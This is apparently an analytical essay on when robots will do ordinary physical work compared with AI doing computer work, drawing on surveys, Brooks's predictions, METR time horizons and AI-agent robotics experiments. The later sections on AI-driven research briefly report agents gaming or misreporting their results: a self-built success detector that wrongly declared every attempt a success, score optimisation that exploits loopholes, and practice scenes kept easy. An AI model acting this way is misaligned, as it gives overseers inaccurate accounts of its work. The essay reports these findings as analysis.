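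Laundry folding is already nearly five years behind the forecast. Robots from Sunday Robotics and DYNA Robotics fold about 99% of garments or towels acceptably, so quality is no longer the main obstacle. The main obstacle now is probably speed, since in February 2026 robots still took about 20 times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that started inside out.

The researchers therefore expected robots to master folding six years before running, but running came first. That fits the wider record, in which robots have become reliable at moving around sooner than at handling objects. However, three milestones are too few to show how good the forecasters were, and only about 30 people answered each question. Even with good forecasts, half of all milestones should arrive after the date by which they were given an even chance.

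In a survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median researcher gave a 50% chance that AI would fold laundry within five years of the survey, and 80% within ten. For assembling IKEA furniture, the figures were 50% and 90%. Both five-year periods have ended, and in 2026 Rivière and Denain still placed furniture assembly in their lowest category, early research. The groups were again small, with 17 people for laundry and 25 for furniture.

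### Why "all tasks" came 69 years before "all jobs"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey of 2,778 researchers, conducted in 2023. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. By this standard, respondents still expected laundry folding to be feasible within ten years, and they gave an even chance that a robot could wire a new house within 17 years, or by about 2040. The wiring question is the survey's best test of ordinary physical work because the robot would get only a one-sentence description and the information a human electrician would have.

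The same researchers expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove theorems publishable in top journals, five years longer than they expected the wiring to take. But AI reached the mathematics milestone first, and robots still struggle to connect the cables inside a PC.

The survey's headline dates are harder to interpret. Respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. A different group, asked about every *occupation*, gave a date of 2116. A job consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ, but one of their suggestions is that people think of physical work when asked about occupations and forget it when asked about tasks. If so, the 2047 date is partly a forecast about computer work.

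Wording also affected the forecasts in another way. Some respondents named the year by which they expected the probability to reach a given level, and others gave the probability for a given year. The first group put a 50% chance for all tasks 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away, so these dates are a rough guide at best.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who began building humanoids in 1992 and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions, most of them in the form "not before" a certain year. He has scored them every year since, and he reviewed them again in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

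| Capability | Not before | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry a parcel from a van to just inside the front door | 2025 (demonstration), 2028 (in use) | No plausible demonstration, according to Brooks |
| Help old people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | No repeatable demonstration of even one task, according to Brooks |
| Get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | 2026 (demonstration), 2030 (expensive product), 2035 (affordable product) | Figure's robot worked in 30 unfamiliar but tidy homes |
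| Dexterous hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040, he hopes) | Not yet due |

None of Brooks's predictions in the table has been proved wrong, and he has already declared the two for 2028 correct. But a "not before" prediction can fail only if the technology arrives early, so a pessimist who had written "not before 2040" on every line would have the same record. Brooks also judges his own predictions, and he counts one as correct when a product appears on time but relies on human help that its makers had not promised. His record is still better evidence than most, because he published his dates when many companies were promising much earlier ones. He says his predictions as a whole have been slightly too optimistic.

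Brooks's newest forecast, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), runs to 2036. He expects the dexterity of robots in real use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands", and thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to stand near unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism. By his estimate, the danger grows with roughly the cube of the robot's weight. Halving the weight would therefore make a robot about eight times safer, but a light robot can't hold up an old person who stumbles.

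This forecast covers physical work directly, but it will be hard to score because Brooks doesn't say how to measure "pathetic" and allows that dexterity may improve markedly. He also runs a company that sells a different kind of mobile robot to warehouses and factories.

Some of the evidence behind the forecast is already out of date. In January Brooks listed 12 objections to humanoid makers' promises. One was that their robots couldn't get up after a fall, but several did at the Beijing games in August. Another was that their batteries lasted minutes, but Xiaomi's factory robots ran for about three hours between charges. He also wrote that every live demonstration of handling objects relied on teleoperation, but Galbot's robot later won a housework contest without human control. His objections about hands and about supporting a person's weight still stand.

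### Forecasts about work on a computer

The shortest forecasts of late 2026 come from people who study the automation of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. All of the paper's forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" will arrive before 2028.

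They describe this second kind of AI both as beating top human experts at virtually all tasks, which seems to include plumbing, and as able to automate all white-collar work, which does not. Their evidence points to the narrower meaning, because the main figures don't measure how well robots do physical work. Their main source is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI itself. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* from August, the main inputs were how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns.

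The group's track record is also about AI in general. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. But by November, they estimated that AI was speeding up its own development by as much as the scenario had expected five months later.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month and now expects superintelligence by 2030. This forecast, too, is about AI that outthinks experts, not robots that do physical work such as cleaning a bathroom. In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. If "full" includes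 manual jobs, as the word suggests, this is the only one of these forecasts that gives a date for physical work.

### What roboticists and robot makers expect

Makers of humanoids and their suppliers give the earliest dates. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review, lists several. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, claimed in January that humanoids would reach human-level ability during 2026. That forecast has almost certainly failed, because less than a month remains and the best published result in unfamiliar homes is 56% on three chores. Elon Musk has said that Tesla could start selling its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, for as little as $20,000. Tesla could meet that sales target with a robot that still needs a lot of help.

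The researchers in the same article are much more doubtful. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in January that no humanoid maker knew how to give its robots enough intelligence for useful work. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics said the idea that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. His doubts deserve some credence because his company makes humanoids and would gain from optimism. But results since January are evidence against the strongest versions of both claims. For example, Figure's robots improved in unfamiliar homes after training on recordings of people, which would be hard to explain if more data were useless.

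Neither LeCun nor Hurst gives a date in the summary, and Newman lists obstacles without naming a year. He points to the shortcomings of robot hands and to long jobs such as plumbing a bathroom, where the robot has to plan many steps and change the plan when a bolt sticks. Robots also need knowledge that nobody has written down, such as whether the hitch in a nursing-home resident's stride is normal or a sign of a fall. A list like this shows what a demonstration may have avoided, but not how long each obstacle will last, which even specialists predict badly, as the LEGO and laundry forecasts showed.

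The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests humanoids may go to homes first. Brooks would find that order strange because he considers real homes one of the hardest settings for a robot.

### How fast production would have to grow

Some forecasts give the number of robots expected rather than what they will be able to do. The growth rates these forecasts imply are easy to compare with recent shipments. More than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures on HumanoidMegaHub. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

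Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion humanoids by 2050. That would require makers to increase their yearly output by about 43% every year for 24 years, even if no robot ever wore out. The head of a humanoid company, quoted by Brooks, predicts that 10% of American households will have robots by 2030, which is about 13 million robots. Yearly output would have to multiply by 3.6 every year until the end of 2030, even if every robot went to an American home.

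| Forecast or precedent | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030 | 260% | 6 months |
| A billion humanoids by 2050 | 43% | 23 months |
| Total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket over eight years | 38% | 26 months |

The last row is Brooks's example of very fast growth for a complex technology. Compared with that example, Morgan Stanley's projection is ambitious mainly because the growth has to last three times as long. The household forecast requires much faster growth, and Brooks says no technology has ever spread that quickly.

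Recent growth is fast enough that the slower of these paths looks possible for a few years. Third-quarter shipments were about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half of the year. But most of the increase came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where a robot is often valuable because it attracts attention, so rising shipments are weak evidence that humanoids are getting better at ordinary work.

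The most dramatic forecasts assume that robots will build more robots. Newman describes a widespread belief among AI people in San Francisco that this will lead to an "explosion" of economic growth. The speed of that growth depends heavily on how long the robot population takes to double. Going from 54,000 robots to a billion takes about 14 doublings, which is 14 years at one doubling a year and three and a half years at one every three months. But the explosion can't start until robots can mine, machine, wire and repair with little human help, so it can't be used to predict when robots will do ordinary physical work.

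### METR's comparison of software and driving

METR has tried to compare progress in physical and computer tasks on the same scale. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon on these tasks does not mean that AI can do every eight-hour job.

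In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to other fields, including Tesla's driver-assistance system. Cars don't attempt separate tasks of different lengths, so METR needed another method:

1. It took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the human driver takes over, for each version of Tesla's software. The data came from a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps.
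2. It gave city and motorway miles equal weight.
3. It converted miles into minutes by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on motorways.
4. It multiplied the result by ln 2, or about 0.69.

The last step converts the mean time between failures (MTBF) into a 50% horizon. The formula used earlier for rescue robots, e^(−*t*/MTBF), equals one half when *t* is MTBF × ln 2. Suppose a version drives 100 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on the motorway. The city miles take 100 minutes and the motorway miles take 50, so the MTBF is 150 minutes and the 50% horizon is 104 minutes.

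By this measure, the horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months, while horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. In November 2026, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months for mostly software tasks.

| | Largely software tasks, November 2026 | Tesla driver assistance, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 20 months |
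| Growth in one year | 10-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Time to grow tenfold | 1 year | 5.5 years |
| Growth in five years, if the rate held | 100,000-fold | 8-fold |

The driving figure has several weaknesses. METR notes that owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. Owners also decide when to take over, so the horizon rises if they come to trust the car more, even if the software stays the same. Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but it doesn't publish the data METR would need. The figure also predates Tesla's unsupervised service, so the rate may have changed.

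More fundamentally, the two horizons measure different things. METR counts a software task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task. A long drive, however, is largely a series of short ones. The driving horizon therefore measures how rarely a car needs help while doing much the same work, whereas the software horizon measures how long and complex a job an AI can finish. Driving also involves no grasping, so even a perfect figure for cars would be of little use in judging whether robots can do laundry.

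METR found no field in its comparison where progress was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that in fields where AI can now replace people for only seconds or minutes, it might manage days or weeks within five years. It added that it had data on few such fields, and that benchmarks tend to be easier than real work. The forecast depends on which rate applies. An AI that can do one-minute jobs today would progress to jobs lasting a full working day in under three years at the software rate, but only to eight-minute jobs in five years at Tesla's rate.

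## How far should field failures change those forecasts?

The record of breakdowns, falls and rescues is a good reason not to apply forecasts about computer work to physical work. It is weaker evidence of how many years separate the two, because robot hardware, software and human supervision have changed since most of those failures.

The argument for a long delay has three premises and a conclusion:

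1. Useful physical work requires high reliability without supervision.
2. Robots have become reliable only slowly after their first successful demonstrations.
3. AI improved quickly at software because data was abundant, retries were cheap and results were easy to check. These conditions are scarce in the physical world.
4. Robots will therefore do ordinary physical work years after AI does comparable work on a computer.

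### How reliable a robot has to be

The first premise is too general, because the reliability a job needs depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a finished chore is worth *V* to the customer, and a failed one costs *C* on average, including damage and the time someone spends putting things right. Leaving aside the price of the robot, it is worth using as long as its failure rate *f* satisfies

*f* < *V* / (*V* + *C*).

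If a finished chore is worth $5, the limits are:

| Average cost of a failed chore | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| $2, such as a minute or two of tidying | 71% |
| $45, such as a broken lamp | 10% |
| $500, such as a flooded floor | 1% |
| $5,000, such as an injury | 0.1% |

By this test, a robot that fails 44% of its chores, as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes, may already be good enough to pick up toys but is nowhere near good enough to help someone out of the bath.

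Many jobs can also be done slowly. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot working 20 hours a day makes up for some of its slowness, and that one working while its owner is out could take five times as long as a person and still be valuable. The market for cleaning and mowing robots is already about $10 billion, despite their narrow abilities. With remote help, a robot needs even less ability to be useful, provided the helper doesn't have to watch all the time.

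The premise does hold for jobs where failures are expensive or irreversible. These include much of the work people most want robots to do, such as cooking and caring for frail people.

### Whether older robots are the right comparison

The second premise has strong support. Driverless cars took almost 13 years to get from DARPA's urban race to a public service, and harvesting robots showed no improvement over three decades of projects. Robots solved Benjie Holson's household challenges within months, and he lowered his minimum estimate for the arrival of home robots from 15 years to six, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. He didn't lower it further because he expects reliability and safety to take a long time after the first good video.

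The best objection is that engineers built most of the older systems one task at a time. A better way to find peppers behind leaves didn't help a robot open doors, whereas an improvement to a foundation model can help with many tasks at once. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which an adapted general model matched or beat single-task specialists on nearly all tasks. Generalist's and Xiaomi's results also show fast recent gains on practised tasks.

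However, the new models have no long track record. Rivière and Denain note that most of the tasks robots already do commercially are simple ones that purpose-built systems handle well. No foundation-model robot has yet gone from a first demonstration to dependable service in ordinary homes, so nobody knows whether the last few errors will be as hard to fix as they have been in driverless cars.

Many of the recorded failures also had little to do with AI. Atlas's forearms overheated, Scorpion's track jammed inside a reactor, and operator mistakes were the most common errors at DARPA's 2015 contest. Such faults become less common as engineers design better joints and companies train their staff, whether or not AI improves. They are therefore poor evidence about how quickly learned policies will improve, but they still affect when autonomous robots will be ready, because a robot with a weak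 wrist will drop things even if its policy is excellent.

### Data, retries and checks

Of the three parts of the third premise, the shortage of data is easing fastest. Recordings of people at work now partly replace robot demonstrations, and AI can produce some of the demonstrations still needed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of coding agents, AI models that write, run and correct programs, on physical tasks. In one system it describes, a coding agent rebuilds a task in simulation from a single recording of the real robot, then writes a program that performs the task there. Policies trained on 100 of these simulated runs per task succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated runs. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the figures were 87 and 46. Each new task cost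 about $21 in AI fees, and each further run cost 80 cents.

That covers only five tasks, all of which the simulator could represent well enough. Holson's experience with variety is less encouraging. He says each step towards generalisation seems to take ten times as much data.

The ability to retry from a saved state is harder to replace, because a robot in a real kitchen has no saved states to return to. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tests coding agents on simulated robots, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 34% of the 456 core tasks under the standard rules. Li and colleagues report that on 391 of the tasks, Astra's success rate rose from 28% to 53% when it could return to saved states without limit. In two-thirds of those successes, it had started from a saved state, so it could repeat the hard part without redoing everything before it.

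*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) shows the same difference between simulation and hardware. Allowing up to ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled Astra's success on the simulated RoboDojo benchmark. The researchers then ran it on eight real robots, normally with an hour per trial and an operator holding an emergency stop. Extra steps did not improve success as easily there, because of safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in time. Astra moved rigid objects correctly in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, so its true success rate at inserting plugs is probably below 24%.

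Robots can partly solve this by learning to reset their own scenes, for example by taking the banana back out of the bowl or scrambling the letters they have just arranged. This works when the objects survive the attempt, but not when the robot spills a drink.

Checking a robot's results is also difficult. Software usually comes with tests that a program either passes or fails, while a robot has to judge from its cameras whether the pot is on the burner. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 AI detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 77% on a benchmark of such judgements, where guessing would score 50%. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that built its own success detector from 16 simulated attempts, then relied on it for 699 more. The detector declared every one a success and was wrong about 91% of them. The agent saved the verdict as a fact, and every later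 session inherited the mistake.

Some physical results are easy to check. For example, a robot can use the gripper's height and the force on it to confirm that a pin is in its hole. Progress should therefore be fastest on tasks with a clear physical end point, and slower on tasks like cleaning a kitchen "properly". METR is cautious about its own figures for a similar reason. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, so developers can readily train on them.

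Robots will probably lag by years, but a lag need not mean slower improvement. METR found that AI's time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, yet were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Robots could follow that pattern, or they could improve at the much slower rate METR found for Tesla's driver assistance.

### How long the remaining errors would take

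A simple extrapolation shows how much depends on which pattern holds. If a robot's failure rate falls from *f*₀ to *f*₁ at a steady *h* halvings a year, the time in years is

log₂(*f*₀/*f*₁) / *h*.

A failure rate of 44% has to halve about 2.1 times to reach 10%, 5.5 times to reach 1% and 8.8 times to reach 0.1%. The table shows how many years this takes under different assumptions. Each of the last three rows changes one assumption from the first row.

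| Assumption | To 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures halve every six months | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Failures halve 0.6 times a year | 3.6 | 9.1 | 14.6 |
| The robot starts at 60%, as with Figure's toy chore | 1.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 of the 44 points are hardware faults, which halve every two years | 1.1 | 3.4 | 8.6 |

Counting from Figure's test in September 2026, the failure rate would reach 1% in mid-2029 based on the first row and in late 2035 based on the second. It would reach 0.1% in early 2031 and spring 2041, respectively.

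The speed of improvement affects the forecasts most. Moving from the first row to the second more than triples every figure, while a worse starting point adds only about three months. The target failure rate matters second most, and it depends on the job. For chores where a 10% failure rate is acceptable, even the slow rate of improvement gives a date in 2030.

Hardware faults have little effect at first but cause most of the delay later. In the last row, the policy makes almost no errors of its own by the time the robot reaches 0.1%, and nearly all of the last four years are spent waiting for better parts. The 2% share is an assumption, since Figure's published counts do not separate hardware faults from other failures.

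Nobody has measured either rate of improvement in unfamiliar homes. The slower rate is METR's rate for Tesla's driver assistance. The faster rate is a round number between the Tesla rate and the rate on practised tasks, where Generalist's and Xiaomi's failures halved every one to two months. Figure has published only one round of tests in 30 homes, and measuring a rate of improvement takes at least two rounds.

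The calculation also assumes improvement is steady and the chores stay the same. Because of the long tail, later halvings will probably be harder than early ones, although larger fleets tend to make them easier. Companies may also use each gain to attempt harder jobs, so the failure rate customers see could stay high even as the robots improve.

### AI agents that do robotics research

All of these rates could rise if AI takes over the research. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 show that AI can already do parts of it.

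In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each team had a day to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. It gained the most in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. An experiment with two teams and one day is too small to estimate the speed-up reliably.

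A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, repeated five of the programming tasks without human teammates, although a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the model took 12 minutes 7 seconds on average over three trials, about 22 times as fast as the team that had used Claude the year before, which took 264 minutes. But the model too failed to fetch the ball, getting the robot behind it and then knocking it about with poor control. The speedup was in work that resembles ordinary programming, and the model still could not handle the part of the job that requires touching an object and reacting to how it moves.

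Other teams have asked AI to train the robot's policy. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran a whole project on four-legged walking in simulation. Much of the agent's work was fixing engineering problems. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models four hours and a graphics processor to design the score, the practice environment and the network for a walking robot. The models made policies of varying competence for a four-legged robot, but none got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

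Li and colleagues cite a system whose AI-written scores produced 86.5% success across eight kinds of simulated humanoid task, compared with 18% for a human-written score. But an AI that optimises a score quickly also finds its loopholes sooner. In another study they cite, human raters judged nine humanoid walking and crawling policies, all of which had earned high marks under a standard score, and found every one unnatural.

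The most ambitious experiments let AI agents run real robots. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, built eight stations, each with a two-armed robot and its own coding agent. The work had two stages:

1. With human feedback, the agents wrote programs that kept the robot within safe limits, judged each attempt and reset the scene.
2. Without human help, they read the literature, changed the training code, ran trials and copied whatever worked at other stations.

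When allowed eight tries per task, the agents reached 99% success on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place and putting pins into holes. If the tries were independent, a robot with a 44% chance of success on each would also reach 99%, so the result is weak evidence of how often first attempts succeed. The agents adjusted after each failure, which probably helped. All three AI models compared solved the block task in simulation, but only one solved it on the real robot.

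In a stricter test by Wang and colleagues, agents practised five tasks on real robot arms for up to 12 hours each, then an operator set up ten new scenes per task. The best agent's finished programs scored 70%, and the other two agents' scored 41% and 36%. Six practice sessions had ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the six resulting programs succeeded in all ten of the operator's scenes, and two succeeded in just four. During practice, the agents had reset the scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones.

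A general model that controls a robot directly can work better than a finished program. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 41% to 88% when it watched and chose each movement, though a typical attempt took 12.8 minutes instead of 3.8. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that a similar approach succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight real-robot set-ups.

AI agents can therefore improve a robot's performance at a particular task within hours, sometimes with no human help after the set-up. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) also found that three coding agents kept improving over successive rounds as they refined their own tools. An explosive acceleration would require a robot system that gets better at improving itself, so that each round brings a larger gain than the last. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no demonstration of this in the published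 work.

### Steps that take real time

Faster programming shortens a project only by the time that people used to spend programming. If physical steps take a share *p* of the project, and AI does everything else *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*).

Suppose AI makes the non-physical steps 20 times faster. If physical steps take half of a project's time, the project goes 1.9 times faster, and the 2.7 years in the first row of the table shrink to 1.4. If they take nine-tenths of the time, the 2.7 years shrink to 2.5. If they take a tenth, the same progress takes five months. The share of physical work is therefore one of the main things forecasters of a robotics boom disagree about, whether or not they put it in these terms.

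Physical trials are the easiest of these steps to speed up, because a company can buy more robots, but the returns diminish. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading one another's results, each robot stood idle for longer, and the amount of AI computation used rose faster than the number of robots.

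Manufacturing takes longer to change. An AI may design a better robot wrist in an afternoon, but a factory still has to make the parts, assemble them and find out which ones crack. Anthropic also distinguishes controlling existing hardware from building new hardware. None of the experiments above included manufacturing.

Wear tests are the hardest to shorten. A joint that should last 5,000 hours takes about seven months to test if it runs day and night, and testing 100 joints at once takes just as long. Engineers can raise the load to wear the joint out sooner, but then it may fail in a different way than it would in use. Parts can wear out even in short experiments, as the rubber pads on Wang and colleagues' grippers did during practice.

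Gathering safety evidence takes many operating hours on a single version of the software, so an AI that rewrote the policy every night would reset the count of hours each time.

Some jobs also limit how soon mistakes can be corrected. Li and colleagues describe a simulated greenhouse in which AI agents had one growing year to find a good climate policy. Three low-cost language models ended up near a standard grower's setting and did worse than a conventional statistical search. They planted in two batches and never used measurements from the season to change what they planted. In a real greenhouse, the next chance to correct that would come a year later.

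AI can reduce the number of physical trials and the time between them. Better simulation removes some trials, and a general model that can already pick up a cup needs few or no trials for that task. The share of work that requires physical trials is likely to shrink most for handling rigid objects, and least for new hardware and jobs where people could get hurt.

### Successes and falls that people get to see

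Much of the public evidence reaches people through someone's choice of what to show, and the choices bias it in both directions.

Companies publish their successes, but Newman's warning about the one good attempt in 100 also applies to research, where a lucky result can be mistaken for learning. Wang and colleagues found that two simulated runs of the same AI model with the same set-up differed by 21 percentage points, so a team that ran both and published only the better one would mislead readers even though the result was real. Missing results can also distort rankings. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams on RoboArena, which compares pairs of policies on real robots, often did not finish their assigned evaluations. If teams give up more often when a particular policy is losing, that policy will rank too high.

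In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported an 88% failure rate on household tasks from Stanford University's AI Index. Five months later, Figure's robot failed 44% of the time in strangers' homes. These rates don't show that failures halved, because the tasks and scoring differed. The April rate also doesn't describe the best robots of late 2026.

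Another problem with viral clips of falls is that they multiply as robots spread. Suppose 1,000 humanoids each work eight hours a day and fall once every 1,000 hours. That gives eight falls a day to film. If the fleet grows to 10,000 and each robot falls half as often, there are 40 falls a day, and someone judging by the clips would conclude that robots were getting worse.

The two biases do not cancel out, because they concern different skills. Company videos mostly show robots folding, sorting and tidying, while popular failure videos mostly show them falling over. Someone who watched equal numbers of each could easily conclude that robots handle objects well but walk badly, which is roughly the opposite of what the field record shows.
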